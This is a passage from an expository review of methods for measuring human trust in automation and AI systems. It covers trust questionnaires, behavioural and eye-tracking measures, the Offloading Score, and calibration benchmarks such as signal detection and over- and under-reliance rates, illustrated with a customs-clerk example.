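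In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues objected that such questionnaires were based on theory, and set out to build one from data. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted a long list of words by whether they related to trust. Then 120 people from the university rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust, and a third group judged how similar pairs of words were. The team turned clusters of similar words into 12 statements. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published this checklist in a journal in 2000, and it became the most widely used trust questionnaire in the field. Wischnewski and colleagues found it in 16 of the 96 calibration studies they surveyed.

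Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". To score the responses, the researcher subtracts each negative rating from 8, then averages the results with the positive ratings. A respondent who gives every positive statement a 5 and every negative one a 2 scores (7 × 5 + 5 × 6) / 12, or about 5.4.

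The checklist has known faults. Its makers asked people about words, and no one rated a real machine in any of the three phases. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales found no report of how the words became statements, and couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the statements. They also called the statistical analysis non-standard. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence that the checklist skews answers towards the positive end (*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*). A researcher can still compare two groups if the skew is the same in both, but a score above the midpoint of 4 doesn't show that someone trusts a system more than they distrust it.

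It's also unclear whether the 12 answers should make one score or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because words that people rated as close to trust were almost always rated as far from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. But people can have mixed opinions of a particular machine even if the words are opposites. The clerk may be sure that the customs system isn't deceptive and still not find it dependable. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), which tested the checklist on descriptions of AI systems, found that the answers fell into two groups, as earlier analyses had. Part of the split may come from the wording, because people tend to answer negatively worded statements differently from positively worded ones, whatever the subject. It's still safer to report separate trust and distrust scores as well as the average.

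The same work gives the checklist some support. In one study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the good version of each, which is a very large effect. A second study varied the system's integrity instead and found effects of 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. So the checklist picks up large differences in how trustworthy a system seems from a written description. These studies don't show whether it picks up the difference between 96% and 98% correctness, which decides whether the clerk should keep checking.

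On Körber's Trust in Automation scale, which is often used for automated vehicles, people rate their agreement with 19 statements from 1 to 5. Two statements are about trust itself (that the respondent trusts the system and can rely on it). The rest are about the system's competence, how understandable and familiar it is, its developers' intentions, and the respondent's general readiness to trust automation. These can help researchers find out why trust is high or low. Researchers should score the parts separately, because an average of all 19 would mix opinions of the system with a personality trait that changing the system won't affect.

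Some newer scales are specific to AI. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes the Trust in AI Scale as covering ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance under one overall trust factor. The Trust of Automated Systems Test separates how well people think they understand a system from how well they think it performs. Having so many scales makes results hard to compare. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared the Jian checklist with another established trust scale and concluded that they measure different things. Two studies that both report a rise in "trust" may therefore have measured changes in different things.

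### When to ask, and how often

People's answers to questions about trust before they use a system reflect their general attitude to machines and what they have heard about this one. Their answers during use show how trust responds to events, and their answers afterwards sum up the experience. Ventura and colleagues measured trust at all three points in a study of 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI system that classified skin lesions. Participants rated their general readiness to trust AI before learning about the system, then completed a questionnaire on their trust in it after an introduction. They rated each of 15 predictions during use and repeated the questionnaire at the end.

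A single rating at the end doesn't show how trust changed during the task. A clerk whose trust collapsed after a serious error and then recovered could give the same final rating of 5 as a clerk whose trust never changed. Yet most studies that use the Jian checklist give it only at the end of a task or block, because rating its 12 statements interrupts the work and may affect how people treat the system afterward.

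The usual alternative is to ask one question repeatedly, such as "How much do you trust the system now?" Each answer takes a few seconds, and together the answers show how trust changes over time. Researchers need these repeated measurements to estimate how quickly trust falls after a fault and how long it takes to recover.

The price is noise. In the first study in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, the 12-item checklist had a reliability of 0.94, on a measure called Cronbach's alpha that runs up to 1 and reflects how well the answers to different statements agree. The Spearman–Brown formula shows what to expect from fewer statements of the same quality. If one statement has reliability r, then k of them together have

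kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the 12-statement checklist has a reliability of 0.94, a single statement would have a reliability of about 0.57, and three would have about 0.80. Averaging one person's answers over many trials removes much of the noise, but it also hides how their trust changed over time. Without averaging, a dip at one moment may be only noise. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-statement version of the checklist as a compromise. The short version responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on the system in much the same way as the full version.

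A single question also leaves each person to decide what "trust" means. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was, and found that people hardly distinguished the three. A question about trust may therefore measure how accurate people think the system is. If so, it would be better to ask them for a numerical estimate ("How many of the next ten drafts will be right?"), which the researcher can compare with the system's record.

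Participants' ratings in that study varied far more with which 15 cases they happened to see than with what they had been told about the system in the introduction. Researchers comparing two groups' ratings need to show both groups the same successes and failures.

### A cut-off for too much trust

In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to turn questionnaire scores into judgments about people's trust. They used the Human-Computer Trust Scale, in which people rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two statements concern competence, for example that the system performs its role very well. Three concern benevolence, for example that the system will act in the respondent's best interest. Two concern risk, and the last two concern laws and other protections. The researcher reverses the risk ratings by subtracting each from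 6, then averages all nine ratings to get the trust score.

Beltrão and colleagues combined surveys in which 711 people watched a short video about police use of facial recognition and 227 watched one about paying by face. After responding to the nine statements, everyone picked one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The team merged neighbouring descriptions until the groups' average scores differed clearly in both studies, which left four groups. In the larger study, their averages were 1.98, 2.79, 3.12 and 3.68. The team then classed scores of 2.30 or less as undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate, and 3.61 or more as overtrust.

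The top cut-off, the overtrust line, is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around the average of the group labelled "I trust it completely". The interval measures how precisely the study estimated that average, not how widely individuals vary. It narrows as the sample grows, so a larger survey with the same answers would have put the line in a different place. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 within each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly 45% of the "completely" group fall below the overtrust line, and about one in six of those who trust the technology "moderately" fall above it. "I mostly trust it" no longer has a group of its own, although the team had started from the view that trusting a system mostly was about right.

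Better statistics would not fix the larger problem. To identify overtrust, researchers have to measure how well the system works as well as how much people trust it. Neither study measured the performance of the facial recognition or the payment system, and the participants hadn't used them. Suppose two groups both average 3.8, one rating a payment system that misidentifies one customer in ten million and the other a system that misidentifies one in fifty. The scale would classify both groups as overtrusting, but at most one of them is, and researchers couldn't tell which from the score.

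A person's score can even rise from adequate trust to overtrust for a good reason. Someone who gives the two competence statements 5, the two risk statements 4 (which reverse to 2), the three benevolence statements 3 and the two legal protection statements 4 has an average of 31/9, or 3.44, which counts as adequate. If the government then passes a strong law on face payments and this person raises the two legal protection answers to 5, the average becomes 33/9, or 3.67, which counts as overtrust, even though the system is unchanged and the person is better protected.

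Beltrão and colleagues modelled their method on one that assigns words such as "good" to scores on a usability questionnaire. That works for usability because more of it is always better, but the right amount of trust depends on the system. They do describe their score ranges as a starting point, warn against reading too much into them, and say that further research should test whether the "adequate" range reflects appropriate trust. On its own, a high score shows only that people trust the system a lot, though it could reasonably prompt someone to test the system.

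### What people do with the system

Many researchers prefer to observe behaviour, since what people do has consequences and doesn't depend on how they interpret a question. The most common measure is how often people accept a system's advice. But this also counts cases in which the person would have made the same choice alone. If the customs clerk accepts 90% of drafts, she may trust the system a lot, or she may work out each code herself and accept the drafts that match.

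In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended which way to turn. They had learned a rule of the sea that usually favours turning right, to pass behind the other ship. In the first experiment, when the aid was correct, they followed 82% of its advice to turn right but only 61% of its advice to turn left. The same students used the same aid in both cases, so the gap probably reflects what they already believed about steering.

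To separate advice from prior opinion, researchers can have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the clerk values a shipment at $10,000, the system suggests $14,000 and she settles on $13,000, the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate. Asking for a first estimate also changes how much people rely on the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which making people commit to a judgement before seeing an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, so clerks may look more careful in such a study than they are at work.

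When automation acts instead of advising, researchers record how often people switch it on and how often they take back control. *How Can I Trust You?* describes relying on a car that drives itself and watches the road under certain conditions as keeping the automation active and paying less attention to the road. But a driver may take over out of boredom or because the car asked, so the log should include the reason. For alarms, researchers need to record Meyer's two behaviours separately: responding when an alarm sounds and relaxing while it is silent. False alarms mainly damage the first and missed events the second, so an average of the two could hide a problem with either.

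How often people check a system's work is another sign of how much they trust it. A clerk who opens the tariff database after every draft presumably trusts the system less than one who never does. But the frequency of checks also depends on how long each one takes. With the figures used earlier, a 15-minute check is worthwhile unless the system is more than 97.0% correct. If a slow database makes each check take 45 minutes, the threshold drops to about 91.1%. A clerk who believes that the system is 95% correct should check every draft in the first case and none in the second. Someone who recorded only her checks would wrongly conclude that she had come to trust the system much more.

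### Workload and self-confidence

Workload has a similar effect. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may rely on automation just to reduce their own work. In several studies, people depended on automation more as their tasks became harder, whether or not they trusted it more. But in Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, students followed 81% of the aid's advice on easy problems and 64% on hard ones. The aid also made more mistakes on hard problems, which the students seem to have noticed.

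Self-confidence matters too, as Lee found in the pasteurisation plant. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested its effect in a simulated warehouse and in a task where participants looked for hostile ships. People used the automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in their own ability. In the ship task, difficulty affected use only between the easiest and hardest levels. In a follow-up experiment, how demanding people found the task also influenced use. Researchers who record behaviour should therefore also ask about self-confidence and workload.

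### Where people look and how their bodies react

Eye tracking records how often and for how long people look at an automated system or at the data behind it, without interrupting them. Researchers usually assume that people watch a system less when they trust it more. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring, which would mean that trust accounts for just under 10% of the differences in monitoring. The evidence is weak because the average comes from three correlations in two studies, one with 35 people and one with six, and gives the smaller study's correlation the same weight as each of the others. Weighting the correlations by the number of people changes the average to about −0.27.

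A third study found the opposite. Participants had to click to reveal extra information before deciding whether to accept the automation's suggestion, and those who trusted it more looked at slightly more information (a correlation of 0.35). Patton suggests that clicking and reading new information is a different kind of act from glancing at a dial because it takes much more effort.

Workload can also make gaze a misleading measure of trust. Patton describes an experiment in which people spent less time looking at an automated task as their other work increased, but trusted it just as much. In another, people both looked at it less and trusted it less. A researcher who had only the eye-tracking data and took less looking to mean more trust would have reported rising trust in both.

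Physiological measures include brain activity, heart rate, muscle activity and the small changes in skin conductance caused by sweating. They are continuous and hard to fake, so they appeal to engineers who want to estimate a driver's trust in real time. But they are still rare, and Wischnewski and colleagues cite only a handful of studies that used them or eye tracking. None of these signals is specific to trust. A driver's heart may speed up because the car is braking late, because the traffic is heavy or because of an argument with a passenger. To measure trust with such a signal, researchers first have to show that it follows trust in that setting while workload and stress stay constant. They usually check this against a questionnaire, so any errors in the questionnaire also affect the new measure.

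### The Offloading Score

People working with current AI tools do more than accept or reject advice. A programmer may ask for a plan, reject half of it, paste in one function and have the tool explain an error message. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance by estimating how much of the work the tool took over.

Their software records a person's keystrokes, clicks and screens, and a language model groups these into steps such as "write code for the timer" or "test in browser". Another model picks out the steps that involved an AI tool and replaces each with the steps an average person would have needed without one. If the real workflow has n steps and the imagined one has m, the score is

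(m − n) / m

Suppose a developer builds a login page in 10 steps, two of them with AI, and those two would have taken 12 steps by hand. Without AI, the workflow would have taken 8 + 12 = 20 steps, so the score is (20 − 10) / 20 = 0.5, which means the tool saved half of the steps.

To test the Offloading Score, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score averaged 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). AI produced 15.2% of the final code in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the four-hour group, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Self-reported mental load was almost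 the same in both groups.

The number of AI-assisted steps also barely differed, at about 17 and 18 per person. The group averages imply that each of those steps replaced roughly eight human steps in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group. Developers in a hurry seem to have handed over bigger pieces of work, which a count of requests wouldn't show. The comparison with the share of AI code isn't decisive, though, because that share was almost three times as high under time pressure, and a study with more than 40 people might well have found the difference significant.

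The main weakness is that the workflow is imagined. Human judges rated over 85% of a sample of replacement steps as at least plausible, but plausible steps may not be the ones a particular developer would have taken. An expert and a beginner who use a tool identically get the same score, even if the beginner couldn't have done the work alone. Counting steps also assumes they are similar in size, though one may take a minute and another an hour.

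Padmakumar and colleagues also asked each developer ten questions about how their own program worked. Developers with higher Offloading Scores tended to give slightly worse answers (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. Leaving out people who don't fit a pattern always makes it look stronger, so the first figure is more reliable. Five of those 11 reported using AI for features they didn't know how to build, and may have learned from it.

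The score measures reliance, which the experiment shows can differ greatly from trust. The one-hour group relied on AI more because the researchers had given them less time. The tools were the same, and the developers had no new reason to trust them.

### How well stated trust predicts reliance

The choice of measure matters because people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance, and found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low".

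Patton's dissertation gives figures from a review of the same question. Across 14 articles, the average correlation between people's stated trust and their use of automation or agreement with it was 0.15. At that level, trust would account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. If you picked two people at random, the more trusting one would be the heavier user about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but both extremes came from small studies, with 18 and 6 people.

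Pharmer and colleagues found a stronger link between trust and compliance in their ship-steering task, with correlations of 0.45 in the first experiment and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Those two groups had about 28 people each, so their true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Patton's average already includes an earlier report of the first experiment, so the 0.45 isn't new evidence. Even at 0.67, trust accounts for less than half of the variation in compliance.

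Poor measurement explains part of the weak correlation between reported trust and behaviour. Noise in two measures multiplies the correlation between them by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a single trust question and a behaviour count both had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as 0.15. Noise could therefore hide a modest relationship, but a strong one would still be visible. Timing may also weaken the correlation. Pharmer and colleagues, for instance, asked about trust once, after 40 scenarios, and compared the answer with behaviour averaged over all of them.

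The low figure also describes differences between people rather than changes within one person. A cautious clerk may check more than a hurried colleague even if she trusts the system more, yet each may check less as their own trust grows. Lee's statistical model did well in the pasteurisation plant partly because it used data from the same operators over time and allowed for each one's habits. When experimenters make automation more reliable, trust and reliance both tend to rise, though Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast. A designer who improves a system should therefore expect use to rise less than trust.

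Intentions are much easier to predict than behaviour. In the two vignette studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, models that included trust explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use a system. But the participants had only read about the systems, and they rated trust and intention within minutes of each other on similar seven-point scales. They had no deadline or other work, and didn't have to spend effort checking a system's output. In practice, these pressures make people's reliance on a system differ from their trust in it. A company that surveys its staff before buying an AI tool shouldn't expect the answers to predict who will use it.

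### Choosing a measure

The right measure of trust depends on why someone is measuring it. An accident investigator mostly needs to know what people did, while a designer who wants to change people's minds about a system needs to know what they think and why.

| Question | Measure | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| What do people think of the system, and why? | A full questionnaire after use, with its parts scored separately | Which successes and failures each person saw |
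| How does trust change after a fault? | One to three questions at fixed points | The system's performance between those points |
| Does the advice change decisions? | Answers before and after seeing it | Whether the advice was right |
| Will people use the automation? | Logs of when they switch it on and take over | Self-confidence, workload and reasons for taking over |
| Do people supervise it? | Logs of checks, or eye tracking | The time a check takes and the other work going on |
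| How much work has moved to an AI tool? | The Offloading Score | Deadlines, skill and understanding of the result |

The customs firm could log which drafts each clerk checks and ask the clerks once a week how many of the next 100 drafts they expect to be right. If a clerk expects 80 and checks none, the firm should look at her workload and how long a check takes before trying to change her opinion of the system. If she expects 99 and checks none, her behaviour fits her belief, and the firm needs to find out whether the system is that accurate.

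## Comparing the trust people have with the trust they should have

The customs firm can now estimate how often its system is right and how much its clerks trust it. But most trust scores can't be subtracted from a success rate, because the two are in different units. Even when they can be, a single overall difference can hide cases where clerks trust the system far too much and others where they trust it far too little.

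### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See consider resolution and specificity as well as calibration, which is the overall match between trust and capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person judges each function or mode of the system separately, rather than holding one opinion of the whole system. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows capability from moment to moment, rather than reflecting only long-term changes.

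Suppose a newer version of the customs system works from equal numbers of typed, scanned and handwritten invoices. A clerk expects it to get 83% of drafts right for each type of invoice.

| Invoice | System is right | Clerk expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 99% | 83% | −16 points |
| Scanned | 90% | 83% | −7 points |
| Handwritten | 60% | 83% | +23 points |

The system's average is also 83%, so the average gap is zero, even though the clerk overtrusts the system by 23 points on handwritten invoices. Those invoices account for 40 of the 51 errors in every 300 drafts. Averaging the gaps without their signs gives 15.3 points, which reveals the miscalibration.

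The clerk's resolution is zero because her trust is the same in all conditions. A colleague who expects success rates of 89%, 80% and 50% distinguishes the conditions perfectly, but each of his estimates is 10 points too low. The firm could help him by telling him the system's overall success rate. This wouldn't help the clerk, who already estimates that rate correctly but needs to learn which invoices are difficult.

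The clerk's good average also depends on the mix of invoices. If handwritten invoices rose to two thirds of the total and the other two types fell to a sixth each, the system would be right 71.5% of the time. She would then overtrust it by 11.5 points on average, although neither she nor the system had changed.

Evidence on functional specificity is mixed. Operators of the pasteurisation plant judged each controller separately, but Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which one inaccurate system led people to check similar, independent systems more often and trust them less. On temporal specificity, Wischnewski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were slow to react to changes in reliability. People also rated a system that had fallen from perfect to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout, so trust in a system depends partly on its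 past performance.

Lee and See report that people also differ greatly in resolution, which is how much their trust changes with the automation's capability. They suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but offer this only as a possibility for others to investigate. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

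### The signed gap

The most direct measure of miscalibration is trust minus trustworthiness. A positive result means overtrust and a negative one means undertrust. The subtraction worked for the clerk because she gave her expectation as a percentage, but it doesn't work for a questionnaire score, which has no unit in common with a success rate.

Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot compare trust and capability directly, because they infer both from other measurements and the two lie on different scales. For example, a person might score 5.4 on the Jian checklist, which runs from 1 to 7, for a system that is right 75% of the time. Rescaling the score so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1 gives 0.73, which would mean the person slightly undertrusts the system. Dividing the score by 7 gives 0.77, which would mean the person slightly overtrusts it. Neither method is correct,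 because a 7 on the checklist means "extremely", not that the person expects the system never to fail.

One way round this is to ask people how reliable they think the system is. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) does this, and evaluates the sensitivity and calibration of people's estimates separately. There is some evidence that people learn from experience. Yu (2019) found that users began with different levels of trust in a simple decision aid, but after repeated interactions their trust came to approximate its accuracy. Trust rose when the aid was more than 70% accurate and fell when it was less accurate than that.

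Trust, in Lee and See's sense, is an attitude that rests on beliefs, such as an estimate of a system's reliability. Two clerks may both expect 90% of drafts to be right, while only one is comfortable depending on them. Researchers can calculate the gap between a person's estimate and the system's actual reliability, but this leaves out part of the trust they set out to measure.

Another approach is to ask users whether their own trust fits the system. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* uses self-assessment because it has no measurements of system performance, and it acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of that performance. Self-assessment is least useful for finding overtrust, since people who knew they trusted a system too much would presumably trust it less.

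*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that judging the balance between trust and capability reveals more about how and why people use automation than measuring it objectively. One of its examples of poor calibration is a person who distrusts an automated vehicle that drives safely and obeys the law. That judgement is reasonable, but it requires knowing that the vehicle drives safely, so someone must still have measured the vehicle's performance, however roughly.

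### The Tufts sorting game

In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University designed an experiment to measure trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so 40 is twice as much as 20.

Players sort puzzle pieces of three shapes on a moving conveyor belt, and can hand over any share of the work to an automated agent called Otto. The game first finds the speed at which each player, working alone, sorts 80% of the pieces. The belt then runs at that speed for three rounds, in random order, in which Otto can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. Otto never puts a piece in the wrong place. Players start each round with all the work and can change the division whenever they like. After every 20 pieces the belt stops, and players report how much they trust Otto and themselves.

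The share of work a player hands over is a better measure of reliance than a switch that is either on or off, and it uses the same unit as Otto's capability. However, matching the two isn't always best, because the right amount of reliance depends on what the person can do as well as on what the machine can do. Suppose that Otto at 50% capability sorts half of the pieces it receives, and that a player can sort any load up to 80% of the pieces on the belt. A player who matched reliance to capability would give Otto half of the pieces. The player would sort 50% of all the pieces and Otto 25%, for a total of 75%, which is less than the 80% the player could sort alone. The best choice would be to hand over only the 20% that the player can't manage, for a total of 90%. That share would also be best if Otto's capability were 80%.

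Goroza and colleagues planned to recruit about 100 Americans. They described the design before they had results and don't appear to have published any since, so it is unclear whether players' trust, their reliance and Otto's capability match on these scales.

### CRiDiT and the trouble with two scores

*CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a prototype meant to calculate the signed gap while a person uses a chatbot. The prototype, CRiDiT (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust), keeps one score for the person's trust and another for the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1, and subtracts the second from the first after each exchange. If the gap exceeds a set threshold in either direction, the prototype displays a warning and may change the instructions to the language model.

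Fifteen people each used it in one session for tasks in hiring, finance or law, producing 144 logged steps in total. A questionnaire set the starting trust score. After that, the score depended mostly on whether the participant accepted each response, and slightly on ratings of qualities such as reliability. The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. From then on, a researcher inserted flaws or corrections into the exchanges without the participants' knowledge and entered a judgement of how serious each one was.

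At the start of every session, before participants had seen a response, the prototype rated them as undertrusting the chatbot. Their initial trust scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, all below the test result of 0.925. But participants were fairly willing to trust the chatbot, averaging 5.02 out of 7 on the questions about trusting it. The prototype had compared their general attitude with the result of a test that had little to do with the tasks.

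The thresholds also didn't work as intended. Ding and colleagues set the strictest one, 0.06, for legal work so that the prototype would intervene most readily there. But the gap between the two trust scores crossed the threshold on only 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% of hiring steps and 82% of financial steps, because the gaps in the legal sessions happened to be small enough to outweigh the stricter threshold. A gap of 0.10 has no fixed meaning when neither score is tied to anything outside the two formulas.

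Timing also created false gaps. In one legal session, a second inserted flaw cut the trustworthiness score to 0.492 while the participant's trust score stayed at 0.876, which looked like overtrust of 0.384. The prototype had lowered the trustworthiness score before the participant saw the flawed response, so the participant could not yet have reacted to it. At the next step, the participant's trust score fell to 0.650.

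Ding and colleagues concluded that the difference between two summary scores was the wrong criterion. Once the evidence is reduced to a single number, the system can't identify what produced a gap or which side needs correcting. If a lawyer finds a chatbot's reasoning sound but its sources weak, the score can only go up or down as a whole. They propose that a future version compare the evidence itself and leave the state of calibration undefined until it has enough evidence about the task.

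They have not tested that proposal, and a study of 15 people can't show how users in general behave. The researcher also assigned the trustworthiness scores, so the study could not test how accurately CRiDiT detects miscalibration. Still, the faults they found in the criterion don't depend on the sample size. A better starting score would remove the false undertrust at the beginning, but a single number would still combine reasoning and sources.

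### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A researcher can avoid the problem of units by counting how often a person accepts or rejects the system's suggestions. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct suggestions that the person rejects.

In the following example, a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. Anyone who rejects a suggestion ends up with the right answer if the suggestion was wrong, and a wrong answer if it was right.

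| User | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 | 12 | 60% | 5% | 84 |
| Ben | 80 | 8 | 40% | 0% | 92 |
| Carl, who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Dora, who accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 |

Ana and Ben both accept 88% of suggestions, so a log of acceptances would show no difference between them, but Ben accepts a third fewer of the wrong ones than Ana does. Dora gets the worst results because she can't tell which suggestions are right, even though her acceptance rate exactly equals the system's success rate, which might look like perfect calibration.

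These rates don't account for what people would have done alone. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do. Each person answers first, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

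For instance, a clerk might start with a wrong answer in 30 cases where the system is right, and switch to the system's answer in 21 of them. Her relative AI reliance is then 70%. In 15 other cases she is right and the system is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 9, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. If both were right in another 50 cases and both wrong in 5, she would finish with 80 correct answers out of 100. That is 15 more than she would have got alone, but the same number as the system alone. With perfect scores on both measures, she would have got 95.

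Schemmer's measures exclude the 55 cases in which the clerk and the system were both right or both wrong. This is sensible for deciding whose answer to prefer, but the 5 shared errors may matter most to the firm. The measures also require people to answer before they see the system's advice, which can itself make them rely on the advice less.

### Judging decisions by what people could have known

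A sensible decision can also count as a mistake in an error rate. With the times used earlier, the clerk should accept drafts from typed invoices without checking them, because the system is right 99% of the time. This takes an average of 11 minutes per draft, compared with about 21 if she checks. But she then accepts every wrong draft from a typed invoice, so her over-reliance rate on these invoices is 100% even though she is following the best policy available.

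The decision-theoretic framework by Guo and colleagues avoids this, because its rational decision-maker has only the information the person has. The framework can also show why Ana does worse than Ben. If the suggestions in the table contained enough clues to identify every error, a rational user would get all 100 results right. A user who had to accept 88 suggestions could get at most 92 results right, by accepting all 80 right suggestions and 8 wrong ones. Ben gets 92, so he loses 8 results only because he accepts too many suggestions. Ana loses 8 for the same reason and another 8 because she is worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Training Ana only to accept fewer suggestions would therefore address half of her loss.

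A benchmark based on consequences also changes which gaps in trust matter. A gap matters only when it leads someone to choose the wrong course of action, and its size in points doesn't show whether it does. The clerk who expects 83% correctness on every kind of invoice will check every draft. She overtrusts the system by 23 points on handwritten invoices but loses no time as a result, because at 60% correctness checking is still slightly better than working by hand, at 58.4 minutes against 60. Her undertrust on typed invoices is smaller, at 16 points, but wastes about 10 minutes a draft. If a missed error wasted 1,200 minutes instead of 600, she would still check everything, but she should then do the handwritten invoices herself, and her overtrust would waste about 22 minutes on each.

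Guo's approach needs more information than the other measures. Someone has to know the probabilities, assign a value to each outcome and decide what the user could reasonably have noticed. Customs clerks with a good archive could provide most of this, but for many other tasks it would be guesswork.

### Benchmarks from signal detection

Signal detection theory measures how well a person can tell two states of the world apart, separately from any general leaning towards one answer. Its measure of sensitivity is

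d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person is guessing, and 5 is nearly perfect. If a hit is accepting a right suggestion and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one, Ana's d′ is z(0.95) − z(0.60), or about 1.4. Dora's is 0, because she accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used the theory to work out how well a person and an aid could do together. Participants judged whether a square of random dots, split about 52 to 48, was mostly blue or mostly orange. They worked alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time. In some experiments the aid gave only a colour, and in others it also indicated how strong the evidence was.

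Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' results with seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions. In the best possible one, each opinion counts in proportion to the sensitivity of the judge who holds it. If the two judges err independently, their joint sensitivity is

d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

Someone who is right 80% of the time without the aid has a d′ of 1.68 if they don't favour either colour, and the aid has a d′ of 2.95. Together they could reach a d′ of 3.40, or about 95.5% correct. Always following the aid's recommendation would give 93%, and tossing a coin whenever the two disagree would give 86.5%.

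The participants' sensitivity was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models, and well below the ideal. It was similar whether or not the aid showed the strength of its evidence. So people can get some benefit from a very reliable aid, but much less than it could give them.

Earlier research had similar results. When a 93% reliable aid reports blue, and both colours are equally common, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the image is blue. A rational person would then need strong evidence of their own before answering orange. In the studies that Bartlett and McCarley reviewed, people adjusted how much evidence they required after hearing from an aid, but by less than they should have. This looks like undertrust, though Bartlett and McCarley warn that other ways of combining opinions would produce the same pattern.

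*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found a similar shortfall in face matching. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated face recognition system that was right 95% of the time. Both those who trusted the system and those who didn't were less accurate with its help than the system was alone. The more people's trust in the system exceeded their confidence in themselves, the more their accuracy improved (a correlation of 0.32). But anyone gains by deferring to a system more accurate than they are, and the same people might have lost the most accuracy with a poor system, so this doesn't mean that trusting people were better calibrated in general.

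### What the usual measurements hide

Few studies use benchmarks as demanding as these. Wischnewski and colleagues found 96 papers, published between 1992 and 2023, that tried to calibrate people's trust. To be included, these papers had only to relate trust in some way to what the system could do. A study that showed only that explanations increased trust didn't qualify, because the added trust might have been unwarranted. The survey includes only two medical papers, partly because many others in medicine aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do.

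The most common method compared people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one. Researchers took higher trust in the more reliable system as a sign of calibration. But people who expected 99% accuracy from a system that was right 90% of the time, and 95% from one that was right 60% of the time, would pass this test while overtrusting both. Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers to avoid this method in particular.

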